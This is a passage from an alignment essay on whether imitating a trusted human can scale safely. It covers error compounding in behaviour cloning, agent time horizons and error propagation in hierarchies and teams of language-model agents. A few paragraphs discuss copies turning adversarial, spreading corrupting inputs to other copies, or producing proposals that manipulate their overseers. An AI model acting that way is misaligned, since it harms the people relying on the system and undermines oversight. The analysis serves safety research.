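Foster and colleagues took up that second question and reached an answer much more favourable to copying. They studied behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, the usual way to train language models. At each step of a recorded run, the training penalises the copy by ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to what Bob did. The penalty is 0.01 if the copy gave his decision a probability of 0.99, and 6.9 if it gave 0.001.

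They proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the trained copy's average shortfall compared with Bob is no more than

8*R* × ln(2|Π|/*δ*)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of candidate models considered in training, and *R* is the most a whole run can be worth. The horizon *T* does not appear.

Suppose the developers have a million candidates and 10,000 recorded runs, and want 99 per cent confidence. If a finished station is worth 1 and an unfinished one nothing, then *R* is 1 and the bound is about 0.015, so the copy loses at most 1.5 per cent of the value on average, whether the station takes 100 decisions or 100,000. If each decision is worth one point instead, *R* equals *T*, and the bound is about 15 points for 1,000 decisions and grows in proportion to the length of the job, not its square.

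The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose Bob and the copy start the same job. They face the same situations until the copy first departs from what Bob would do. So the probability that the copy departs at least once when doing the job equals the probability that at least one of its predictions would differ from Bob's decisions if it were predicting them as he did the job. Developers can estimate the second probability from Bob's recordings, without the copy having to go off course. Logarithmic loss suits this approach because the penalties in a run add up to ln(1/*Q*), where *Q* is the probability that the copy gave to Bob's whole sequence of decisions.

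The quadratic bound still holds, and a copy whose error rate is fixed at 1 in 10,000 can lose 48 steps out of 1,000. But longer recordings contain more of Bob's decisions, so a copy trained on them should have a lower error rate per step. In the example with 10,000 recorded runs, the chance of any departure in a run is at most about 1.5 per cent, so a copy trained on 100,000-step runs must make far fewer errors per step than one trained on 100-step runs.

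That reasoning requires recordings as long as the work. Foster and colleagues assume that Bob supplies *n* complete runs of *T* steps each. He can do that for station plans, but he can't supply even one recording of a million years of research, so the theorem gives no assurance about Harris's version of the scheme, however well the training goes.

The favourable result also has three conditions:

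* *Realizability.* One of the candidate models must behave exactly like the demonstrator.
* *Shared parameters.* The copy must use the same learned machinery at every step, as modern neural networks generally do. If it has to learn a separate rule for each step, the number of things to learn grows with *T*, and the quadratic dependence returns for jobs in which each step has its own value.
* *A deterministic demonstrator.* Bob must always do the same thing in the same situation.

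The Bob who approves 70 per cent of borderline plans, depending on his mood, fails the third condition. Foster and colleagues proved that for demonstrators like him, again where each step has its own value, the number of recordings must grow with *T*² in the worst case. It grows only with *T* if no single decision can make the outcome much better or much worse.

When the three conditions hold, asking Bob for extra advice does not improve the worst-case guarantee, but Foster and colleagues found that it can help for a different reason. They describe a two-step job in which the demonstrator's first decision is extremely complicated and the second can make up for a poor first one. A copy that only has recordings needs a great many of them to learn the first decision. With DAgger, the copy can skip learning that decision and learn how to make up for a poor one, which is easy. Their example is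 artificial, but it suggests that a developer might sometimes get further by training the copy on how Bob corrects mistakes than on how he normally does the job.

Foster and colleagues then trained imitators on four tasks. In the first two, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps.

| Task | What happened as the horizon grew |
|---|---|
| Making a simulated stick figure walk | Performance relative to the demonstrator stayed about the same |
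| Playing the Atari game *Beamrider* | It stayed the same or improved slightly |
| Steering a simple simulated car around obstacles | It worsened slightly |
| Closing nested brackets in the right order | It clearly worsened |

They attribute the last two results to the demonstrator. Closing a longer string of brackets requires keeping track of more open ones, so the behaviour to be copied gets more complicated as the horizon grows. A rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity rose with the horizon, strongly for the brackets and mildly for the car.

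In every experiment, the demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator. Foster and colleagues chose this design so that realizability would hold, meaning that the imitator could in principle copy the demonstrator perfectly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that errors need not compound when a perfect copy is possible, but no neural network architecture is known to be capable of copying Bob perfectly.

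### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Without realizability, training can only pick an imperfect copy, and how it picks starts to matter. Suppose there are two candidates for imitating Bob, who follows his manual exactly in 99 jobs out of 100 and in the other does one thing that isn't in it. The first candidate always follows the manual, so it matches Bob's whole run 99 times out of 100. The second improvises at random on 1 per cent of its decisions, so in a job of 1,000 decisions it will almost certainly depart from Bob somewhere.

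The first candidate's logarithmic loss is infinite because it gave zero probability to something Bob did. The second gave some small probability to everything, so its loss is finite. Training on this loss therefore selects the second candidate, which goes wrong in practically every job, over the first, which is nearly always right.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that, like language models, produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When none of the candidate models matches the demonstrator that produced the text, next-token prediction can select one whose error exceeds the best candidate's by a factor that grows in proportion to the text's length. The paper concludes that there is little hope of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better in the worst case, but leaves open whether access to the demonstrator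 would make one possible. It also questions whether its measure of error is meaningful for language models trained on large amounts of text, so the result may be too pessimistic about practice.

Foster and colleagues found that when the best candidate is close to Bob but not identical, the guarantee depends on how closeness is measured. If the candidate is close only in its average error rate per step, plain behaviour cloning, which counts disagreements, can lead to a loss that grows with the horizon. If it is close on a stricter measure that compares whole runs, logarithmic loss still gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon. The first candidate in the invented case fails the stricter test because it rules out something that Bob does. A developer would want candidates that are very accurate and never rule out anything Bob might do, but no recording of Bob can show that a candidate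 meets the second requirement.

Copying errors can be much worse when actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a steering wheel, instead of choices from a list. A copy that turns the wheel by 10.01 degrees instead of 10 has taken a different action from Bob. It will do this on every step, so counting departures is useless, and the outcome depends on whether the small differences grow.

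Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 5 per cent at each step is about 130 times larger after 100 steps. Their result applies even to systems that look safe because disturbances die away quickly by themselves and the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably.

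The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings, so the copy can't tell which one it is in. Each system has its own demonstrator, whose way of correcting disturbances would make the other system unstable. A copy that imitates either demonstrator well will therefore destabilise one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle down when left alone, but it wouldn't be imitation. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that doing nothing led to larger errors than imitation at first but smaller ones in the long run.

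Their theorem applies to copies that react smoothly and predictably to each new state, and there are ways around it. The copy can commit to a sequence of four or eight actions before it looks at the result, or it can use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise and can represent more complicated behaviour. Both helped in the simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations also prevent the problem, even with simple behaviour cloning. But if the system itself is unstable, so that disturbances grow when nobody corrects them, errors can grow exponentially in the worst case under any method that learns only from recordings.

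These results apply most directly to robots. Bob's copies would mainly write text and code, which are made of separate symbols, and the theory predicts that errors grow more slowly in that kind of work.

### Language models that read their own errors

All of these bounds are worst cases, and in practice a language model might recover from most of its mistakes or get worse with each one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simple task. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it was given one word and had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model didn't need to plan or remember any facts, because it was given everything it needed.

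Almost every model got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reported before, so carrying a wrong total forward does not by itself explain the decline.

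Sinha and colleagues tested two possible reasons why a model does worse later in a conversation: the conversation is longer, and it contains the model's own mistakes. They rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, so length was part of the explanation. Larger models lost much less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect. But in all of these models, including the largest, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the proportion of errors in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

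One possible cause is how these models learn. They are trained to predict how a document continues, and a document with many wrong sums is likely to contain more. For an imitator of Bob, this suggests a feedback loop that the earlier formulas leave out by holding *e* constant. Suppose the copy rereads its recent work, and that work contains several decisions Bob would never have made. Those decisions are evidence that the author is not quite Bob, so the most likely next decision is another that Bob would not make.

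Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, called "thinking" models, did not have this problem. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the answer right over continuing the text plausibly. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned about each turn afresh, without referring back to its previous answers. For models that don't think, deleting the earlier conversation reduced the effect, while instructing them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

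This is encouraging for long runs of work, but less so for the safety case for copying. If reinforcement learning cures self-conditioning, it also makes the model less of an imitator, because it brings back training towards a score. Developers can avoid that training if a fresh start works instead, but only for tasks in which the copy doesn't need to remember much.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. Among the thinking models available in 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Better models can therefore go much further before they fail. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where several courses of action may be right and mistakes may be easy to undo. However, Sinha and colleagues also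 found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of AI agents.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested which parts of a job fail first by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one each time, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier in the ledger, the model had to flag it as a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the conversation throughout.

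The three parts behaved quite differently over 20 runs:

* *Spotting duplicates* got worse. The error rate per step was 0.0019 in the first 200 steps and 0.011 afterwards.
* *Copying codes and adding numbers* had a fairly steady error rate of about 0.004 per step, although the data doesn't rule out a moderate rise.
* *The counter* was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

The later steps required the model to remember more, which may explain the rise in duplicate errors without any deterioration in the model. For codes that had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The additional errors came from codes that had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in the ledger, and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as duplicates. Bob's copies would face the same difficulty in any long project, so an error rate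 measured over the first week would understate the later rate.

Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record, and the counter went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter once, in the model's own earlier answer. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later record included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

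The counter shows that a copy may be unable to recover from a mistake that anyone who knows the right answer could easily fix. One wrong number makes every later line wrong, as Ross and Bagnell assumed, unless something outside the model provides the correct number. In Serval's experiment, the reminder came from a program that always had the correct count. Real projects seldom have such a program for the things that matter. Serval worked alone and mainly with one small model, so the exact rates will not carry over to larger systems.

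### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The simplest account of long tasks, given at the start of this section, assumes that every stretch of work has the same chance of going wrong. Data from METR, a research organisation, can test this assumption. METR gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and records how long skilled people need for each. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

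In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would spend on the task. On that view an agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The theory also makes a prediction that is easy to check. The length of task that an agent completes 80 per cent of the time should be

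ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322

times the length that it completes 50 per cent of the time.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, the task lengths at 80% and 50% success were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant failure rate predicts a ratio of 0.322, which would make the shorter length 19 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, since the estimates are noisy. He also warned that the tasks may not be typical of real work, because a computer can mark all of them, they involve no other agents, and they put little pressure on resources.

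More recent models show a similar gap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted curves to METR's published data on individual attempts. In the newer of two data releases, ten models had 50 per cent horizons of at least 100 minutes, and nine of them had fitted ratios no higher than 0.25. In the older release, all five models with horizons that long had ratios below 0.322, and the highest was GPT-5's, at about 0.29. One or two low ratios could be noise, but this many suggest that the simplest theory is wrong.

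Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all, and that the rate falls as a task proceeds. He was relying on a more flexible formula for the chance of getting through a task of length *t*:

exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The number *s* sets the time scale, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is less than 1 and rises if *k* is more than 1. According to Zhao, the analysis that persuaded Ord put *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people.

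If an agent's failure rate falls as it works, an agent that got through the early part of a long task would be likely to finish it. A falling rate also means that the agent fails more often on short tasks than the constant-rate theory predicts.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, one that does not treat a task as a chain of steps. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A task's length could act as a similar rating, so that a 16-hour task is a stronger opponent than an 8-hour task instead of two 8-hour tasks in a row. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). The 80 per cent horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that is 14.75 minutes, close to METR's figure of 15.

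The theories diverge further at the levels of reliability that Bob's army would need. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, they imply:

| Theory | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 51 seconds |
| Task length as a rating | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

The 99 per cent column is entirely extrapolated, and even the 80 per cent horizon is uncertain. Zhao cites an analysis in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed that horizon by about a factor of ten.

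Those differences in difficulty also undermine the argument that failure rates fall. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 200 minutes. Across all the tasks, the agent's 80 per cent horizon is about 13 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon is about 52 minutes. The ratio is again about a quarter, even though the failure rate never changes within any task. The rate only seems to fall because most successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proved that curves of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that *rises* during a task.

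Zhao proposes looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, completing a task of length *t* twice in two attempts should be as likely as completing a task of length 2*t* once. If the rate rises during a task, the two shorter successes should be more likely, because neither attempt reaches the later part, where the rate is higher. By the same reasoning, the 50 per cent horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one if the rate is constant. Zhao cites a separate analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, on average across models.

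On its face, this points to rising failure rates. Zhao also compared attempts made at different times, which makes it less likely that shared technical faults explain the agreement. The results pointed the same way for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five in the newer release that Zhao could test this way. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer release gave a clear result. The whole method also rests on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation.

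The most important assumption for Bob's copies is that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If so, the results suggest that agents become more likely to fail as they proceed, as they would if their errors built on one another. Otherwise, long tasks may be harder for AI, minute for minute, than short ones. Zhao suggests testing these explanations by having agents repeatedly attempt the opening parts of a single long task, stopping them at different points, and by planting errors along the way to see whether they recover.

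## Errors in a hierarchy of copies

In a hierarchy, no copy has to work for long. A copy checking only whether one tunnel might flood can finish in a few dozen steps and start afresh on the next question, without rereading its earlier mistakes. The drawback is that the final answer depends on many copies, most of which never see one another's work.

### Ten calls and 111,111 copies

Christiano set out the basic difficulty in 2016. Suppose each decision by a copy has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, a team combines ten such decisions, and one bad decision is enough to spoil the result. The chance of a bad result is

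1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%

The team may be able to do more than any one copy, but it fails almost ten times as often. If ten such teams combine their results in the same way, the chance of failure rises to 63 per cent. Christiano warned that after several such rounds failure could become almost certain, even if the initial chance was tiny.

Now take a full hierarchy. Every copy splits its question into ten, and there are five levels below the top, so the number of copies is

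1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

Even if each copy has only a one in a million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10.5 per cent. That is roughly the same as the chance of an error in the ten calls in Christiano's example, even though these copies are 10,000 times more reliable. A sixth level would raise the chance to 67 per cent.

Whether one bad copy matters depends on its job. Christiano reasoned about the worst case, in which a copy with a 1 per cent error rate acts as an adversary 1 per cent of the time and behaves well otherwise. If copies can act on the world directly, a single adversarial copy can switch off the pumps in an occupied tunnel, and nobody higher in the hierarchy can undo the harm. But most copies in a hierarchy only answer questions, and whoever asked may notice a wrong answer.

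The calculation also assumes that copies fail independently. If all ten copies fail on the same rare questions, the team's failure rate stays at 1 per cent, but no member can notice when the team fails. This matters even more for schemes in which copies vote.

### How many errors the parents must catch

A copy that asks a subquestion is the parent of the copy that answers it. Let *e* be the probability that a copy spoils its own part of the work, for instance by asking the wrong subquestions or drawing the wrong conclusion from good answers. Let *b* be the number of subquestions a parent asks, and *c* the share of bad subanswers it catches and replaces with good ones. Assume that any bad subanswer the parent misses makes the parent's own answer bad.

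At the bottom of the hierarchy, the probability of a bad answer is *q*<sub>0</sub> = *e*. Higher up, an answer is good only if the parent does its own part well and no bad subanswer gets past it. For a copy with *n* + 1 levels beneath it, this gives

*q*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − (1 − *c*)*q*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>*b*</sup>

As long as these probabilities are small, this is close to

*q*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ≈ *e* + *b*(1 − *c*)*q*<sub>*n*</sub>

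So each level adds *e* of its own and multiplies what it inherits by *r* = *b*(1 − *c*). Working up from the bottom,

*q*<sub>*n*</sub> ≈ *e*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*<sup>*n*</sup>)

If *r* is below 1, this never exceeds *e*/(1 − *r*), however deep the hierarchy is. If *r* is above 1, errors multiply on the way up. To keep *r* below 1, the parents must catch more than 1 − 1/*b* of the bad subanswers, which is 90 per cent when each question splits into ten.

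The table gives the probability of a bad answer at the top, as a multiple of *e*, when *b* is 10. The multiples hold only while the resulting probability is small.

| Share caught | *r* | 2 levels below the top | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 111 | 111,111 | 11 billion |
| 80% | 2 | 7 | 63 | 2,047 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

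When parents catch 95 per cent of errors, the hierarchy is only about twice as likely to be wrong as a single copy, at any depth. When they catch 80 per cent, the chance of error roughly doubles at each level. If a single copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the answer at the top is more likely to be wrong than right once there are 19 levels below it, and the chance of error levels off at about 84 per cent. If parents catch nothing, a single copy's chance of error is multiplied by the number of copies, because each of them can spoil the result.

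Asking fewer questions at a time also helps. With three subquestions instead of ten, parents who catch 80 per cent of errors bring *r* down to 0.6, and the error never exceeds 2.5*e*. The hierarchy then needs about ten levels to reach roughly 100,000 copies, but extra levels do little harm once *r* is below 1.

An average catching rate can be badly misleading, though. Suppose 95 per cent of errors are slips that every parent catches, and the other 5 per cent are plausible misreadings of a geological survey that no parent catches. The average is 95 per cent, which corresponds to a factor of two in the table. But the misreadings pass through every level, so after five levels they alone make the top answer about 5,600 times as likely to be bad as one copy's work. The parents therefore have to exceed the threshold for each kind of error separately. Since they are copies of the same man as the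 children, they may well miss the same errors. Checking an answer also has to be much easier than finding it, because a parent asks for help when it doesn't have time to do the work itself.

Epidemiologists use a threshold of the same form, in which an infection dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits an infection model to teams of language-model agents. The model's parameter for how susceptible an agent is to errors corresponds roughly to 1 − *c*, and its matrix of who is exposed to whom corresponds roughly to *b*. The fitted curves closely followed the observed spread of errors in several layouts, including a hub with spokes, a chain and a mesh. Errors saturated quickly where agents were highly connected or relied on a hub. The close fit makes the comparison with contagion reasonable, though fitting curves already observed is easier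 than predicting new ones correctly.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tries to predict how vulnerable a whole team of agents is to errors. It measures how individual agents respond to erroneous input, then combines those responses according to the team's layout. In its formulas, the result also depends on where the error enters and which output counts as the team's answer, so a single value of *c* for a whole hierarchy is a simplification.

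### Failures that better copying would not prevent

The arithmetic above treats a hierarchy as a machine with some faulty parts. Yet a hierarchy of Bobs could go wrong in three quite different ways:

* *A copy departs from Bob.* It misreads a survey that he would have read correctly. This is a copying error.
* *Bob himself breaks.* The copy is faithful, but it receives a message or a task so strange that the real Bob would have reacted badly too.
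* *Every part works and the whole goes wrong.* One copy lists the bus routes with the fewest passengers, another works out which of those cost the most, and a third draws up a timetable without them. Each does what Bob would do with that fragment, and together they cut off a hospital, which Bob would have noticed at once if he had seen the whole plan.

Perfect fidelity would prevent only the departures from Bob. Catching bad subanswers doesn't help with the bus timetable either, because no subanswer is bad.

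William Saunders, another alignment researcher, described how a faithful copy might break. Some input, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, could turn a copy against the system, and that copy could then pass it to others. The input might be in the original question, or a copy might produce it by chance. Yudkowsky's 2021 remark about breaking even a faithful simulation of Bob points to a similar danger.

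One proposed defence is to let each copy see so little at a time that no harmful message would fit. But a copy that sees only a few words can't judge what the work is for. Critics of this defence doubted that such a hierarchy could do anything complicated unless its members blindly followed a program. The defence would therefore protect Bob from strange messages but make the failure with the bus timetable much more likely.

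Hubinger also doubted that the restricted version could do much, and preferred to let people see more. He argued that HCH is a group of people, who can follow an instruction not to run arbitrary programs. He thought that with careful instructions, HCH was more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI than to be unsafe. One critic replied that human society is also a group of people, and often does things that no intelligent individual would decide to do. Hubinger accepted another critic's point that anyone can make HCH safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it safe means little unless one also says how much it can do.

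### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky recalled asking Christiano what a large team of small agents would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano had described people who live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

The name comes from the philosopher John Searle. He imagined a man in a room who speaks only English but follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that following rules is not understanding. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. If the conversation turns to ordering dinner, the man's taste in food doesn't affect the order, because he doesn't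 know the conversation is about dinner.

Yudkowsky thought goodness could get lost in the same way. If good people each carry out one step of a program, that doesn't make the program good. Letting them break the rules when their conscience objects wouldn't help, because they can't tell whether the program is doing good or harm. So a system made of aligned parts is not always aligned. Some narrower claim might still be true and support Christiano's scheme, but Yudkowsky didn't know what claim Christiano was relying on.

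Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on the general claim. In his view, systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures inside them, such as a search for whatever gets the highest score. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no dangerous optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and then repeat. This is a narrower claim, but it makes the plan depend on whether such combinations can become capable enough.

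Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. It uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table that contains them. He imagined copies of an agent that starts with only arithmetic, is clever enough to reach algebra by the end of the day, and then stops for good. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, unless they were blindly running the program of an AGI.

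He chose the example because it has no simple metaphor. Acceleration gives people some grasp of second derivatives, but he knew of no everyday picture that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design. Even if one existed, he thought someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. Having the copies work one after another would help only to the extent that each could fit its day's understanding into notes for the next.

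Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would partly avoid this difficulty and could do good things. As he understood the scheme, it couldn't use them, because developers would never collect enough training examples if each took a person a month. He also understood that the agents would start out less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

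Christiano answered that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each had little time. He thought the obvious way to settle the disagreement was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him than Hessian-free optimisation. He wanted to know in advance which tasks Yudkowsky would count as hard.

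A team could also exceed its members' understanding by generating huge numbers of proposals and keeping the ones its members approve of most. Yudkowsky expected this process to find proposals that manipulate the members. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, which would put the project "back to square one". He concluded that their real disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be divided into small pieces.

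Some work can clearly be divided among copies. In a later forum discussion, a supporter gave the example of deciding where to buy a house when there are hundreds of cities to choose from, each with dozens of neighbourhoods. An army of clones could each examine one feature of one neighbourhood, others could combine those reports into a view of each neighbourhood, and the best neighbourhoods could go through a knockout tournament. Every clone understands its piece and why it matters. Yudkowsky's example was hard because it required learning a new concept, which no clone has to do here.

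### Early experiments with divided work

The toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 are among the easier cases. One was to find the shortest route between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links. A hand-written program showed how to divide up each question, but *H*′, the model trained to imitate that program, produced the answers that *X* learned from. Errors could therefore come from *X* or from a parent that asked the wrong subquestion or misused a good answer.

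*X*'s early answers were useless, but the hierarchy could still train it because the simplest questions needed no help from *X*, so *X* could learn those first. Training also started with small versions of each problem. This suggests that a hierarchy can work even if its members are very unreliable early on, provided the lower levels become reliable before the higher ones depend on them.

Christiano and colleagues also noted that the training questions must cover every subquestion that comes up, as well as the questions the developers care about. They could use a ready-made set of questions for the toy problems, but somebody would have to design one for realistic work.

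In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn proposed to measure directly how errors pass through such a system. He planned to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose, and see how the overall failure rate changed. The overseer is the person and the copies of the model that together produce the training answers. Christiano funded the work.

Möhn's first report covered a tiny version of the original system on easy tasks, without reinforcement learning. Its one encouraging result was that the model became more reliable than the team it was learning from, whereas in the 2018 experiments the model was always less accurate than the team. This suggests that training on a team's answers can remove some of the team's errors instead of adding to them. Möhn said that his own mistakes had made some of the other results useless, and that the rest mostly confirmed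 that he understood the code. He left alignment research in 2020 with the project unfinished.

### Teams of language-model agents

Researchers have since run much larger experiments on teams of language-model agents. These agents divide up work and pass each other answers as Bob's copies would, though they aren't copies of a trusted person. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

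In the independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator handed out parts of the job and checked the results, as the top copy does in a hierarchy with one level below it. In other teams, the agents debated among themselves, with or without an orchestrator. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as a single agent.

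The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not measure how often a bad answer spreads. In an independent team, one agent's error can't mislead another because the agents never see each other's work.

A simpler measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, reported in the paper as about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent teams succeeded at 37.0 per cent of tasks, centralised teams at 46.3 per cent and single agents at 46.6 per cent. These averages give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. After accounting for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues also found that the larger amplification figures had no significant effect on success.

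Their breakdown by kind of error says more about what an orchestrator catches:

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Failure of coordination | none | 0% | 1.8% |

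Orchestrators greatly reduced omissions but had much less effect on numerical errors, so the share caught seems to depend on the kind of error. More communication did not always help. Teams that combined an orchestrator with debate had coordination failures in 12.4 per cent of cases and more numerical errors than the baseline.

Teams with some form of checking made an average of 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent. This figure differs from *c* because it also counts new errors that the team introduced. Still, it is no evidence that today's orchestrators catch the 90 per cent of errors that a deep hierarchy with ten subquestions would need them to catch.

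The kind of task mattered more than the kind of team. Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, since one agent could study official filings while another read the news. On PlanCraft, which consists of planning tasks based on Minecraft, centralised teams lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing.

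These results fit Christiano's view that the dispute depends on whether work can be divided, and they show that dividing it badly hurts performance. They probably understate what a hierarchy could do, because the fixed budget left each team member less room to think, while Christiano's scheme would give every copy a full sitting. The teams were also tiny. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and one of the two models they tested at that size did best with seven.

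*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) tested flat, sequential and hierarchical teams by deliberately disrupting the messages between agents. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the disrupted runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical ones. When a message failed to arrive, the sequential and hierarchical teams lost their only route for the evidence, while the flat team had a second, direct route. The weakness is therefore the single route, and a hierarchy could avoid it by letting the top copy see some of the original evidence directly.

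The second route did little about errors that nobody noticed. In the runs where the researchers could compare detection, flat teams failed 32.1 per cent of the time, and 51.6 per cent of those failures were silent. Hierarchical teams failed 94.7 per cent of the time, and 18.1 per cent of those failures were silent. Silent failures therefore made up about 17 per cent of runs in both layouts. For Bob's engineers, silent failures are the worst kind, because a team that knows it has failed can stop and ask.

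Errors can also spread through many steps before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to where they first went wrong, and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin and the first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one collection of runs, the median delay was five steps for invented facts and 8.5 for misread observations. This difference is uncertain because there were only ten misread observations, but an error based on real evidence would plausibly be harder to spot.

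Some errors pass from a manager to the agents below it. In a system called CaptainAgent, a fifth of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task. Even perfect work by the other agents would then have answered the wrong question.

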